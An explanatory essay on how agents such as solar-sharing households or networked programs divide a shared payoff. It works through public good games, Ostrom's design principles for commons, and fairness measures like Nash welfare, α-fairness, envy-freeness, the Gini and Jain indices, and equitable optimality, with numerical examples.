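# Fair division of shared payoffs among interacting agents, with and without a central authority

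## What does it mean for agents to share a payoff, and why is fairness hard to arrange?

When several agents produce something together, or draw on the same stock, they have to settle how much each gets. An agent is any decision-maker, such as a person, household, program or robot. The shared payoff they divide may be money, electricity, water or computing time. Philosophers and economists have long argued over what makes such a division fair, usually assuming a government that can compare the claims and impose an answer. Engineers encountered the same problem in networks of devices with different owners and no central authority.

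A house with solar panels rarely generates exactly as much power as it uses. On a sunny afternoon it has a surplus, which would be wasteful to discard and can be expensive to store in batteries. On a dark evening it runs short. The houses on a street can therefore connect and pool their power. Pitt and Diaconescu, in *Interactional Justice for Sustainable Management of Common-Pool Resources*, call this a decentralised community energy system. The residents must then decide who gets how much power each evening, which they did not have to do before.

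Arrangements like this already exist. The European Commission's *Setting up an energy community* describes producing and sharing renewable energy in a group as a right under EU law, and Williamson (2026), in *The towns where households are earning solar credits*, reports on six remote communities where households earn credits from their neighbours' rooftop solar. Each scheme needs a redistribution rule, a procedure that sets every member's share. *Fairness of Energy Distribution Mechanisms in Collective Self-Consumption Schemes* (2025) compared several rules in simulations of 250 randomly generated communities. Average household savings peaked at 12%, at 40% solar uptake. Giving priority to the members who had received the least local energy over the year did best on equality, but proportional shares and an auction among members did best at rewarding contributions.

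### Public goods, common pools and free-riding

In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Elinor Ostrom (2009) sorted goods by how hard it is to keep people out and how much one person's use reduces what is left for others. Street lighting is a public good because it is hard to keep passers-by from using the light, and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. A fishery is a common-pool resource because it is just as hard to close off, but a fish caught by one boat is no longer available to the others. Pooled electricity is similar to a fishery in that a unit used by one house is no longer available to the rest.

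Free-riding means taking a share of a joint benefit without contributing to it. In a desktop grid, where people lend one another the idle time of their computers, a free-rider runs jobs on other people's machines but never lends their own. A common pool also tempts people to take too much out. Two well-known arguments hold that people usually give in to these temptations. The economist Mancur Olson argued that rational, self-interested people will not act in their common interest unless their group is quite small or someone can coerce them. Garrett Hardin described the "tragedy of the commons", in which every herder on an open pasture gains by adding animals, so they keep adding them until the grass is gone.

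Game theorists study the contributing half of the problem with the linear public good game, which Pitt and Mertzani (2024), in *Self-Governing Multi-Agent Systems*, set out in a lecture course. Let each of n agents hold one unit of a resource and provide some part p of it to the group. Agent i then earns

Uᵢ = (a/n)(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) + b(1 − pᵢ), where a > b and a/n < b.

The left-hand term is the agent's equal share of the value produced from the group's contributions, and the right-hand term is the value of what the agent kept. With five agents, a = 2 and b = 1, a contributed unit is worth 2 to the group but only 0.4 to the giver, who would get 1 by keeping it. If all five give everything, each earns 2. If one holds out, it earns 2.6 and the others earn 1.6. If nobody gives, everyone earns 1. An agent earns 0.6 more by keeping its unit, whatever the others do, so five rational agents all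 keep theirs and earn 1 each instead of 2.

The fairness of the division hardly comes up in this game, because the formula gives everyone an equal share, whether or not they contributed.

### A game with scarcity and cheating in it

Pitt, Busquets and Riveret (2013), in *The pursuit of computational justice in open systems*, thought the standard game unrealistic in several ways. Its players cannot take more than their allotted share, and checking up on them costs nothing. They therefore used a variant, which they label LPG′. It runs over many rounds, and all its quantities lie between 0 and 1. In each round an agent

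- finds out what resources it has, g, and what it needs, q, where q is always greater than g;
- demands an amount d and provides an amount p to the pool, where p cannot exceed g;
- receives an allocation r;
- takes an amount r′, which may differ from r.

The resources it ends up with are R = r′ + (g − p), that is, whatever it took from the pool plus whatever it held back. Nothing it takes carries over to the next round. Its utility has two parts:

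- if R ≥ q, then U = aq + b(R − q);
- if R < q, then U = aR − c(q − R).

An agent gains a from each unit that meets a need, gains b from each unit beyond its need, and loses c for each unit of unmet need. Pitt and Mertzani add the condition a > c > b, so an agent gains less from a surplus unit than it loses from a missing one.

In one example round, there are three houses, with a = 3, c = 2 and b = 1. All three behave well, meaning they provide everything they have and demand only what they need. The pool holds 1.2. The redistribution rule gives each house an equal share, and any part of a share above a house's demand goes to the other houses. No share exceeds demand here, so each house gets 0.4.

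| | Has g | Needs q | Provides p | Demands d | Allocation r | Takes r′ | Ends with R | Utility U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| House B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| House C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

House A supplied half the pool but ended up with the lowest utility, 3 × 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. On its own, it would have had 0.6 units and a utility of 1.6.

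Now suppose that A secretly provides only 0.3 and keeps the other 0.3. The pool falls to 0.9 and the ration to 0.3. A ends with 0.6 units and a utility of 1.6, while B drops to 0.3 and C to 0.5. A has cheated by the rules of the game, but it has only got back to where it would have been without any neighbours. Whether A is a free-rider or a house with a grievance depends on what one thinks a fair share is, and the rules do not define one.

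A house could cheat in two other ways. House C could take 0.5 when its allocation is 0.4, leaving only 0.3 for whichever house draws from the pool last. A house could also overstate its need. That would gain it nothing in this round, because every honest demand already exceeds the ration, but it would help under a rule that served large demands first.

The three utilities add up to 2.4 both before and after A's cheating. This is because nothing multiplies the pool in LPG′, whereas in the standard game contributions grow when agents pool them. As long as no house gets more than it needs, a unit is worth the same a + c to whichever house receives it, so a single round only decides how the total is divided. Pooling gives each house a chance to have its full need met in some rounds, which no house can manage alone. Pitt and colleagues measure this with a separate score, satisfaction, which rises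 when an agent's allocation at least equals its demand and falls when it does not. An agent whose satisfaction stays below a threshold for a set number of rounds leaves the group and never rejoins it. In the table nobody's demand was met, so the equal ration, though it looks fair, has moved all three houses closer to leaving. The same 1.2 units would have covered A and C in full, with B waiting for a later round.

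### What stands in the way of a fair division

Scarcity is the most obvious obstacle to fairness. In every round, the agents together need more than they have, so any division leaves at least one of them with less than it needs. How fair the divisions seem may also change considerably when they are judged over fifty rounds instead of one.

The agents also supply the resources, so a pool of solar power, unlike a reservoir filled by rain, shrinks if House A feels cheated and contributes less. Running the scheme uses resources from the same pool. Pitt and colleagues summarise simulations in which agents could increase their monitoring whenever someone reported a violation. When cheating was frequent and monitoring had no cap, the agents used up the whole pool on catching cheats and had nothing left to divide. Tolerating a little cheating would sometimes have used fewer resources.

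Fairness is also hard to arrange because only the agent itself knows its g and q. The others know its demand because it has to state one, and its allocation because one of them computed it. They can also meter what it provides and takes, at some cost, so they can catch House C taking more than its allocation. They can see that House A provided 0.3, but not whether it had 0.3 or 0.6 to give, so they cannot enforce a rule that each agent provide all it has.

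Some violations come from error or necessity, as when a sensor fails or a household runs short and takes more. A workable scheme has to expect such violations and distinguish them from malice without a controller. The agents in these systems have different owners, need not share a goal, and may join or leave at any time. Decisions come too fast and too often for a human operator. The members must choose their own rules and accept the penalties those rules impose. Pitt and colleagues remark that if agents can ignore a sanction, the system might as well allocate at random.

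Real neighbours have no common scale for comparing how much unmet need hurts each of them. The game leaves out this difficulty by giving every agent the same coefficients a, b and c, so that a unit of unmet need hurts each house equally.

### Kinds of justice, and three families of theory

Distributive justice concerns who receives which benefits and burdens. Procedural justice concerns how the group reaches its decisions, including whether the procedure is open and fit for its purpose, and what resources it takes to run. Retributive justice concerns what should happen to an agent that breaks the rules. A street could be fair in one of these ways and unfair in another. The residents might vote openly on a formula that leaves House C without power, or divide the power well and then expel a family over one faulty meter. The three kinds also affect one another, since overly harsh penalties drive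 out members whose panels the pool needs. In the monitoring simulations, stricter sanctions were not necessarily better, even for a population that mostly complied.

Discussions of distributive justice often start from Aristotle's maxim that equals should be treated equally, and unequals unequally, in proportion to their relevant differences. Nearly all the later disagreement is about which differences are relevant. Pitt and colleagues group the theories into three families, and the three houses show how much these families can differ.

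Theories of *equality and need* give priority to whoever is worst off. They include egalitarianism, Marxism and the theory of John Rawls, who accepted economic inequalities only where they most benefit the least advantaged. The associated principle is to satisfy basic needs equally. Since the pool of 1.2 covers two thirds of the total need of 1.8, each house would get two thirds of what it needs, or about 0.47 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.33 for C.

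Utilitarians and many economists judge a division by the total welfare it produces. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* explains their view, goods matter only insofar as they increase welfare. In the solar round, every division that uses up the pool and gives no house more than it needs has the same total, 2.4, so a utilitarian has no reason to prefer one of them to another.

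*Equity and desert.* On this view, each agent's share should be proportional to its contribution. The houses would get back 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, exactly what they put in, so pooling for a single round would make no difference to them. Pitt and colleagues place the libertarian Robert Nozick in this family. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats libertarians separately because they generally object to imposing any pattern of shares.

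Measures of fairness tend to reflect these disagreements, because each is based on a view of what should be equal. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher listed seven principles of distribution, which he called canons, and judged each inadequate on its own.

### Ostrom's evidence that groups can govern themselves

Olson and Hardin would expect the street to fail unless an outsider took charge or divided the pool into private property. Ostrom spent decades testing this against real commons. She and her colleagues screened more than 500 case studies to find those with comparable records. Of 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well, a larger share than among the 12 that government agencies ran. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had worked out informal rules about who could fish where and how much.

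In Ostrom's laboratory experiments, eight people divided tokens between a safe investment and a common resource that paid less the more they overused it. The group would have earned the most by putting 36 tokens into the resource. Theory predicted 64, and people who could not talk to one another put in even more. Once they could talk, they cut back and earned more, although nothing bound them to their promises. Pitt and Diaconescu stress that Ostrom did not claim to have refuted Hardin or Olson. Much of the pessimistic prediction holds when people are strangers and cannot communicate, but she objected to assuming that everyone who shares a resource is in that position.

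No specific rule turned up in all the successes. What the lasting commons had in common was more general, and Ostrom stated it as eight design principles. Five of them bear most directly on dividing a payoff:

- **Membership:** everyone knows who may use the resource and who may not.
- **Congruence with local conditions:** the rules for giving and taking suit the place, and those who bear more of the costs get more of the benefits.
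- **Participation in rule-making:** most of the people whom the rules affect can help to change them.
- **Monitoring:** those who watch the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
- **Graduated sanctions:** penalties start very low and grow if an agent offends again.

Ostrom cites a review by Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás of more than 100 studies, two thirds of which found most of these principles in robust systems and not in failed ones. That is good support for the view that systems with the principles tend to last, and Ostrom presented them as factors that affect a commons' chances of survival. Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis made a stronger claim in *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*. They wrote six of the eight principles in formal logic, ran them as software among simulated agents, and concluded that the principles are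 necessary and sufficient for an enduring institution.

That conclusion seems too strong for evidence from simulations, because the agents behave as they were programmed to. In a related experiment, groups that voted on how to admit and expel members approached full compliance even when every agent began with only a 20% chance of complying. But the agents also became more compliant whenever a majority had just complied, so compliance reinforced itself once it was common. The simulations do show that software can follow rules like Ostrom's, and *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) draws on that work in its research agenda for AI agents in buildings and energy systems.

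### "Distributive" and "distributed"

Distributive justice concerns the division of benefits and burdens. Whether justice is "distributed" depends on who does the judging. Engineers use the word for work that many machines share with no machine in charge, so distributed justice has no central judge. A king who divides the harvest well practises distributive justice, but it is not distributed because he alone decides.

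A self-governing group can still have a central authority. In the simulations of Pitt and colleagues, the members vote on rules and appoint one another to roles, but one agent, the head, still computes the allocation and announces it to everybody. David Burth Kurka and Jeremy Pitt use the term "distributed distributive justice" for a more radical arrangement, in which fair shares have to come out of the agents' local dealings with one another. On the solar street, House B would then have no head to report to, so it would have to notice for itself that A was sending less than before and decide how to respond the next time A ran short.

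## Which criteria are used to judge whether a division is fair?

To object to its share, House B needs some test of what a fair share would be. Most tests start from an outcome vector, a list of what each agent ends up with. In the vector [4, 2, 0], the first agent has 4 units, the second has 2 and the third has nothing. The units may be kilowatt-hours, money or utility, as long as more is better.

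### Sums, minimums and products

The simplest criteria turn the agents' utilities u₁, u₂, …, uₙ into one score. A division meets the criterion if no other available division scores higher.

- Utilitarian welfare is the sum, u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ.
- Egalitarian welfare, or maximin, is the utility of the worst-off agent, min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ).
- Nash welfare, after the mathematician John Nash, is the product, u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ. Many papers use the sum of the logarithms instead, which puts positive outcomes in the same order.

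| Outcomes | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 2, 0] | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| [3, 2, 1] | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| [3, 2, 0] | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| [1, 1, 1] | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The sum is 6 for both [4, 2, 0] and [3, 2, 1], so a utilitarian has no reason to move a unit from the richest agent to the one with nothing. Maximin considers only the lowest payoff, so it ranks [3, 2, 1] and [1, 1, 1] equally, although the second total is half the first. The usual fix is to break ties by comparing the second-lowest payoffs, then the third-lowest, and so on. Ogryczak, Luss and colleagues (2014), in *Fair Optimization and Networks*, call this lexicographic maximin.

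Nash welfare, the product of the agents' utilities, ranks [3, 2, 1] above [1, 1, 1] without modification. But a single zero makes the product zero, so [100, 100, 0] scores the same as [0, 0, 0]. Utilities in the solar game can also be negative, and two houses' negative utilities would multiply to a positive score.

One advantage of the product is that it works without a common scale for needs, which neighbours on a real street don't have. If House B starts to count its utility in pence instead of pounds, its numbers and every product grow a hundredfold, so the order of the divisions stays the same. The sum, however, would then depend almost entirely on B, and the minimum would hardly ever be B's.

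### Fair shares in a communication network

Network engineers use closely related criteria to divide bandwidth. Suppose two cables in a row can each carry 1 unit of traffic. One long connection runs through both cables, and each cable also carries one short connection. If the long connection gets x, each short one can get 1 − x.

Under max-min fairness, no connection can gain without taking from one that has the same amount or less, which here means half a unit each. *A Computational Justice Model for Dynamic Resource Allocation in Ad Hoc Networks* (Ospina and Sánchez, 2025) describes max-min fairness more loosely, as a situation where nobody can gain without someone else losing. That condition is Pareto efficiency, which every value of x from 0 to 1 satisfies.

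Proportional fairness maximises the sum of the logarithms of the shares. This is equivalent to maximising Nash welfare, and *A guide to formulating fairness in an optimization model* (2023) also calls it the Nash bargaining solution. For the two cables, it maximises log x + 2 log(1 − x). Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/x = 2/(1 − x), so x = 1/3. Moving from a proportionally fair allocation to any other feasible one cannot produce total percentage gains larger than the total percentage losses. For example, moving x from 1/3 to 1/2 would increase the long connection's share by 50% and reduce each short connection's share by 25%.

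A single formula covers all these cases. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (Reuel and Ma, 2024), a survey of agents that learn by trial and error from rewards, defines the α-fair utility of a share x as x^(1−α)/(1 − α), or log x when α = 1. The designer chooses α and maximises the sum of these utilities over all agents. For the two cables, the long connection gets 1/(1 + 2^(1/α)).

| α | Long connection | Each short connection | Total traffic |
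|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 (utilitarian) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 (proportional, Nash) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.59 |
| very large (max-min) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

*Mechanism design and equilibrium analysis of smart contract-mediated resource allocation* (2025) calls the efficiency lost to a fairness requirement the "price of fairness". Here, max-min fairness reduces total traffic by a quarter. With ten cables and ten short connections, it reduces traffic by 45%, because every unit given to the long connection takes up room on all ten cables. Proportional fairness reduces traffic by only about 8% in the same network. In *Fair and Efficient Resource Allocation*, Ogryczak warns of such steep losses when designers look only at the worst outcome. By picking α, the designer makes a moral choice about how much traffic to give up for the long connection.

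### Letting each agent value the shares

So far, a single number has measured each agent's outcome. *The Optimization Trilemma* (2026) dates the study of fairness in multi-agent systems from the cake-cutting problem, in which people divide a single good but care about different parts of it. Households on a street could face the same problem with a shared car charger that has afternoon, evening and night slots. Suppose each household divides 6 points among the slots to show how much it values each one.

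| | Afternoon | Evening | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| House A | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| House B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| House C | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A takes the afternoon, B the evening and C the night. By their own valuations they get [4, 2, 2].

A division is proportional if each of the n agents values its share at 1/n of the whole or more. This one is proportional, because each agent values its share at 2 or more, which is at least a third of 6. A division is envy-free if no agent would rather have someone else's share. This one is not envy-free, because B values its own slot at 2 and the afternoon at 3. A division is equitable if all the agents get the same value from their shares, but here one agent gets a value of 4 and another gets 2.

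No other way of assigning whole slots removes the envy. If A keeps the afternoon, B is content only with both remaining slots, which leaves C with nothing. If anyone else has the afternoon, A envies them. The houses could end all envy by leaving the charger off, which is why envy-freeness needs an efficiency requirement as well. They could also rotate the slots daily so that everyone gets the same bundle over three days.

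When values add up and the group hands out everything, an envy-free division is always proportional. If I value nobody's share above my own, mine must be worth at least the average to me. The charger example shows that a proportional division is not always envy-free.

With pooled electricity, everyone wants more of the same thing, and the conflict is instead between envy-freeness and equitability. In the earlier solar round, each house got 0.4 units, so no house envied another. But the utilities of Houses A, B and C were 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, with House A's the lowest because it needed the most. An equitable division would give them 0.44, 0.40 and 0.36 units, and each would have a utility of 0.8. House C, which needs 0.5 units, would then envy House A's larger share. This equitable division also has the highest minimum utility and the highest product of utilities, since the total utility is 2.4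 however the houses split the pool.

Equitability assumes that a share A values at 0.8 is worth as much to A as a share C values at 0.8 is worth to C. Proportionality and envy-freeness assume much less, because they only require each agent to compare shares using its own valuation.

### Dividing by contribution

Unlike these tests, the equity principle described by Pitt and colleagues depends on who supplied the power. It requires outcome divided by contribution to be the same for everybody. If three agents contributed 3, 2 and 1, the outcomes [3, 2, 1] are perfectly equitable in this sense, because each agent gets 1 unit per unit contributed. An equal split, [2, 2, 2], gives them 0.67, 1 and 2 units per unit contributed.

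The word "proportional" is confusing because it has several meanings. Pitt and Mertzani, in their list of fairness criteria, use it for a division in which all agents receive the same share. That is stricter than the 1/n test, which A's afternoon slot more than passes, and it is nearly the opposite of a share in proportion to contribution. Proportional fairness in networks is a different criterion from all of these. "Equity" also has two meanings. It can refer to rewards for contributors, but Reuel and Ma use it for a rule about transfers from better-off to worse-off agents.

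Dividing by contribution fails when an agent contributed nothing, because the ratio of payoff to contribution is undefined. Contributions can also be hard to measure when agents produce something jointly. One way to measure them is the Shapley value, which averages what an agent adds to every possible group of the others.

*Credit Fairness* (2026) uses a less strict test for pools whose members bring unequal endowments. Its sharing index divides an agent's total utility in the pool by the utility it would have had by keeping its own endowment in every round. A value below one means that pooling harmed the agent. For the single solar round, House A's index is 0.6/1.6, or about 0.38, and House B's is 1. House C's index is undefined because it would have had zero utility on its own, even though it gained more than any other house. Over more rounds, the index would usually be defined.

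### The Gini index and Jain's index

Economists usually measure inequality with the Gini index, which is computed from a Lorenz curve. The curve plots the total outcome of the k worst-off agents against k, with straight lines joining the points, starting from the origin. For the outcomes [4, 2, 0], the totals are 0, 2 and 6. If everyone had the same amount, the curve would be a straight line from the origin to (n, T), where n is the number of agents and T is the group's total.

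The Gini index is the area S between that line and the curve, as a fraction of the whole area under the line. The area under the line is a triangle with base n and height T, so it measures nT/2. Therefore

G = S / (nT/2) = 2S/(nT).

For [4, 2, 0], the triangle has an area of 9. The area under the curve is 0 + 1 + 4 = 5, which leaves S = 4 and G = 8/18 = 0.44. The other standard formula adds up the differences between all pairs of agents and divides by nT, which gives the same result, (2 + 2 + 4)/18 = 0.44.

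The formula also appears in print as S/(2T), which cannot be right in general. It equals the true index multiplied by n/4, so it is correct only for groups of four. In a population of 1,500 it would overstate the index by a factor of 375, and an ordinary level of inequality would score far above 1.

Jain's index comes from network engineering:

J = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)² / (n(x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)).

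Jain's index equals 1 when all shares are equal and 1/n when one of n agents has everything. If k agents share equally and the rest get nothing, it equals k/n, which makes it easier to interpret than the Gini index. *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021) reports both indices and lists among the advantages of Jain's index that it does not depend on population size or the unit of measurement.

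| Outcomes | Running totals | Gini | Jain | Area below the Lorenz curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [4, 2, 0] | 0, 2, 6 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 5.0 |
| [3, 2, 1] | 1, 3, 6 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 7.0 |
| [3, 2, 0] | 0, 2, 5 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 4.5 |
| [1, 1, 1] | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1 | 4.5 |

Both indices give [1, 1, 1] a perfect score, although its total is half that of [3, 2, 1] and no agent is better off. Neither index measures total output, so a street could improve its score by reducing power to the better-supplied houses without giving it to the others.

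### Equitable optimality

Kostreva and Ogryczak (1999), in *Linear Optimization with Multiple Equitable Criteria*, worked out a theory of fair division that does not reward this kind of waste. They wrote it for costs, where less is better, but it carries over to benefits with the signs reversed. They start from rankings of outcome vectors and require them to be consistent, so that if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. They then add three axioms:

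- Impartiality: it makes no difference which agent gets which outcome, so [4, 2, 0] is exactly as good as [0, 2, 4].
- Monotony: raising one agent's outcome without lowering anyone else's is an improvement, so [4, 2, 0] is better than [3, 2, 0].
- The principle of transfers: moving a small amount from a better-off agent to a worse-off one is an improvement, as long as the amount is smaller than the gap between them. So [3, 2, 1] is better than [4, 2, 0].

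Many rankings satisfy all three axioms, but they differ in how much total output they allow to be given up for more equality. One vector equitably dominates another if every one of these rankings places the first above the second. A division is equitably optimal if no available division equitably dominates it.

Checking every possible ranking is impossible, but Kostreva and Ogryczak proved that comparing the running totals is enough. One vector dominates another exactly when none of its running totals is lower and at least one is higher. The proof uses an older result that whenever the running totals compare in this way, a finite series of swaps, transfers and plain gains, each allowed by the axioms, turns the worse vector into the better one.

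The running totals are also the points of the generalized Lorenz curve. This curve shows actual amounts, so it ends at the group's total, whereas the ordinary Lorenz curve shows shares of the total and always ends at 100%. One division equitably dominates another if its generalized curve is never below the other's and is above it somewhere.

When the division changes from [3, 2, 0] to [4, 2, 0], only the best-off agent gains. The running totals go from 0, 2, 5 to 0, 2, 6, so the change is an equitable improvement. Yet the Gini index rises from 0.40 to 0.44, and Jain's index falls from 0.64 to 0.60. Both indices correctly show more inequality, because the richest agent is further ahead, but inequality is only part of what makes one division better than another.

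The area below the generalized Lorenz curve avoids this problem. It equals nT/2 − S, and it grows from 4.5 to 5 in the same move. The area is the sum of the running totals, with the last one halved, so it grows whenever one of them rises and none falls. Simulations of reputation systems have used it in place of the Gini index for that reason.

A larger area does not prove that a division is fairer, though. If [1, 1, 1] becomes [4, 2, 0], the area grows from 4.5 to 5 and the total doubles, but the lowest payoff falls from 1 to 0. The running totals (1, 2, 3 and 0, 2, 6) cross, so the theory does not rank the two divisions and the decision-maker has to choose. Some studies report the Gini index together with the total, but an improvement in both does not prove that a division is fairer either. When [10, 1, 1] becomes [7, 7, 0], the total rises from 12 to 14 and the Gini index falls from 0.50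 to 0.33, yet the lowest payoff again falls from 1 to 0. This problem does not arise with two agents, because their only running totals are the lowest payoff and the total.

A group that wants a single score can use generalized Gini welfare. It sorts the outcomes from worst to best, multiplies them by fixed, decreasing weights and adds the results, so a unit counts most when the worst-off agent has it. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, [3, 2, 1] scores 10, [4, 2, 0] scores 8, [3, 2, 0] scores 7 and [1, 1, 1] scores 6. Kostreva and Ogryczak showed that if the weights are all positive and strictly decreasing, any division with the highest available score is equitably optimal. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that putting all the weight on the worst-off agent turns the score into maximin, and that putting a tiny weight on the others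 gives a "regularized" version of maximin. A higher generalized Gini welfare score is better, whereas a higher Gini index means more inequality.

Monotony is the axiom most open to dispute. In its favour, a ranking that cared only about equality would rate a network in which everybody free-rides and nobody has anything as highly as a thriving one with equal shares. But people often mind when others get ahead. de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck, in *Fairness in multi-agent systems*, describe a model by Fehr and Schmidt in which an agent's utility is its own payoff, minus a penalty for each agent that has more and a smaller penalty for each agent that has less:

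uᵢ = xᵢ − (α/(n − 1)) × (total by which others exceed i) − (β/(n − 1)) × (total by which i exceeds others).

This α is unrelated to the one in α-fairness. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.3, moving from [3, 2, 0] to [4, 2, 0] lowers the poorest agent's utility from −1.5 to −1.8 and the middle agent's from 1.4 to 1.1. Only the richest agent's utility rises. The running totals of these utilities before and after the move cross, so the move is no longer an equitable improvement by this measure.

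The feelings in this model affect what people do. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. de Jong and colleagues cite an analysis of many such experiments in which proposers offered 40% on average and responders turned down 16% of the offers, giving up real money. So monotony is convincing for kilowatt-hours that cost nobody anything, but if a street adopts it, some neighbours may not welcome House A's extra unit.

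### One round or many

A group that divides something every night also has to decide whether to measure fairness each night or over a longer period. If three houses take turns receiving 1 unit a night, the Gini index is 0.67 every night, the highest possible with three agents. After three nights, each house has had 1 unit, and the index of their totals is 0. If the houses instead get 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27 every night, the nightly index is only about 0.09, but the index of their totals is still about 0.09 after a year, and the same house always gets the least.

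The small permanent bias looks fairer than taking turns when each night is judged separately, but it is less fair over the whole year. Pitt and Mertzani plot both versions of the index for their simulated agents, whose allocations were rather unfair in single rounds but very fair overall.

Accumulated totals, however, ignore the order of events. If House A gets the unit for the first ten nights, House B for the next ten and House C for the last ten, the index also ends at 0, but C has to wait twenty nights for its first unit. In the solar game, C might well have left by then, since agents leave after too many rounds without satisfaction. For a need that cannot wait, such as heating in winter, it is better to judge fairness night by night.

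When chance affects the payoffs, fairness can be judged by the actual outcomes or by the expected ones. If two houses toss a coin for 2 units, the outcome is always [2, 0] or [0, 2], but the expected outcome is [1, 1]. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that designers should score the expected outcomes, because averaging the scores of the actual outcomes cannot guarantee fair treatment. By that standard, the coin toss is perfectly fair. This seems reasonable if the houses repeat the toss every evening, but doubtful if they toss only once.

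### What someone has to know to apply the test

Ospina and Sánchez compared ten fairness measures from network engineering by the information they require, whether they account for time, and whether they suit a network without a controller. Computing Jain's index or proportional fairness requires complete information and a central point. Max-min fairness and envy-based measures can in principle work without a controller, though Ospina and Sánchez consider max-min ineffective when conditions keep changing. Only two of the ten measures allow for changes over time. Ospina and Sánchez conclude that no measure does well on every criterion and suggest combining several.

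Envy-freeness suits a group with no central authority, because House B can check its own case if it can see what the others received. The 1/n test requires even less information, since B needs to know only the total, its own share and the number of houses. To compute a Gini index, someone must collect every house's outcome. On the solar street, meters could supply the allocations, but an index of utilities would also require each house's true need, which only that house knows. A house that overstated its need would look worse off than it was and distort the index.

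An index also does not show which agents did badly. Ospina and Sánchez make this criticism of Jain's index, and it applies to every impartial measure, because impartiality means that swapping two agents' outcomes leaves the score unchanged. The Gini index of [4, 2, 0] is 0.44 whether the agent with nothing is a free-rider or the house that supplied most of the power. Dividing outcomes by contributions before computing the index would account for that difference. The index still could not show that the same family had been last all winter, because it does not record which outcome belongs to which family.

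### Which measures recent studies use

*A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) identifies two approaches. Some researchers build fairness into the score the agents maximise, usually through α-fairness or generalized Gini welfare. Others compute a separate fairness measure F, such as the variance, the Gini index or Jain's index, and combine it with total utility U as (1 − β)U + βF.

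When F is Jain's index, the mixture's ranking of outcomes can depend on the unit of measurement, because changing the unit rescales U but not F. The wasteful [1, 1, 1] outscores [3, 2, 1] once β exceeds about 0.95. Measuring the same payoffs in units ten times as large lowers that threshold to about 0.68, so a value of β means little without the units.

Designers who train agents to be fair often use welfare functions. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines minimum welfare, generalized Gini welfare and Nash welfare over the agents' expected returns. *FairDICE* (2025), which balances the competing objectives of a single learner, trains with α-fairness and then reports the sum, Jain's index and Nash welfare. *The Optimization Trilemma* treats efficiency and fairness as separate goals and adds the agents' comfort as a third.

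In experiments where a trained program allocated a common pool among people, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) reported the surplus, the Gini index, how many players were still receiving anything, and when the pool ran out. Efficiency and equality conflicted only in games where the pool ran out early. In those games, a larger surplus went with more inequality (a correlation of 0.81), while in games that lasted to the final round, it went with less (−0.5).

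Few researchers explain why they chose their measure. Reuel and Ma found that definitions of fairness in reinforcement learning are highly inconsistent, that some are mutually exclusive, and that the choice among them is often arbitrary. They attribute this partly to researchers borrowing α-fairness from computer networks and welfare functions from economics, each with its own assumptions.

The literature on language models is even less settled. Allmendinger, Deck and Müller (2026), in *Where Are the Humans?*, reviewed 23 studies of systems in which several language-model agents work together. Most treated fairness as an intuitive idea without defining it. Seventeen reported some result on fairness or ethics, but only five of those used formal games, in which there is a payoff to divide. One of the games was a commons scored with the Gini index, and Allmendinger and colleagues object that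 this implicitly assumes an egalitarian view. A follower of Nozick would accept very unequal shares if they resulted from voluntary exchange.

Abdellatif (2026) reviewed 18 studies of fairness in multi-agent systems, with software engineering in mind. Together, the studies frame fairness as a combination of principles for trustworthy AI, less bias between groups, and the way agents interact in a collective. The tests they use include accuracy on bias benchmarks and disparities between demographic groups. Neither test measures how agents divide a payoff, so a system could do perfectly on both and still leave one agent with nothing.

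## How does the rule for dividing a shared payoff change who gains?

Suppose Ada puts £10 into a joint project, Ben puts in £6 and Cleo £2. The project turns their £18 into £27. If they split it equally, each receives £9, so Cleo gains £7 and Ben gains £3, but Ada loses £1. If they divide it in proportion to their contributions, Ada receives £15, Ben £9 and Cleo £3, so they gain £5, £3 and £1 respectively.

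Equal shares are fairer than proportional shares if only receipts count, with a Gini index of 0 against about 0.30. Proportional shares are fairer in net gains (receipts minus contributions), where their index is still about 0.30 but that of equal shares rises to about 0.59. Proportional shares are also fairer in the return on each pound contributed, because everyone gets £1.50, while equal shares return £0.90 to Ada, £1.50 to Ben and £4.50 to Cleo.

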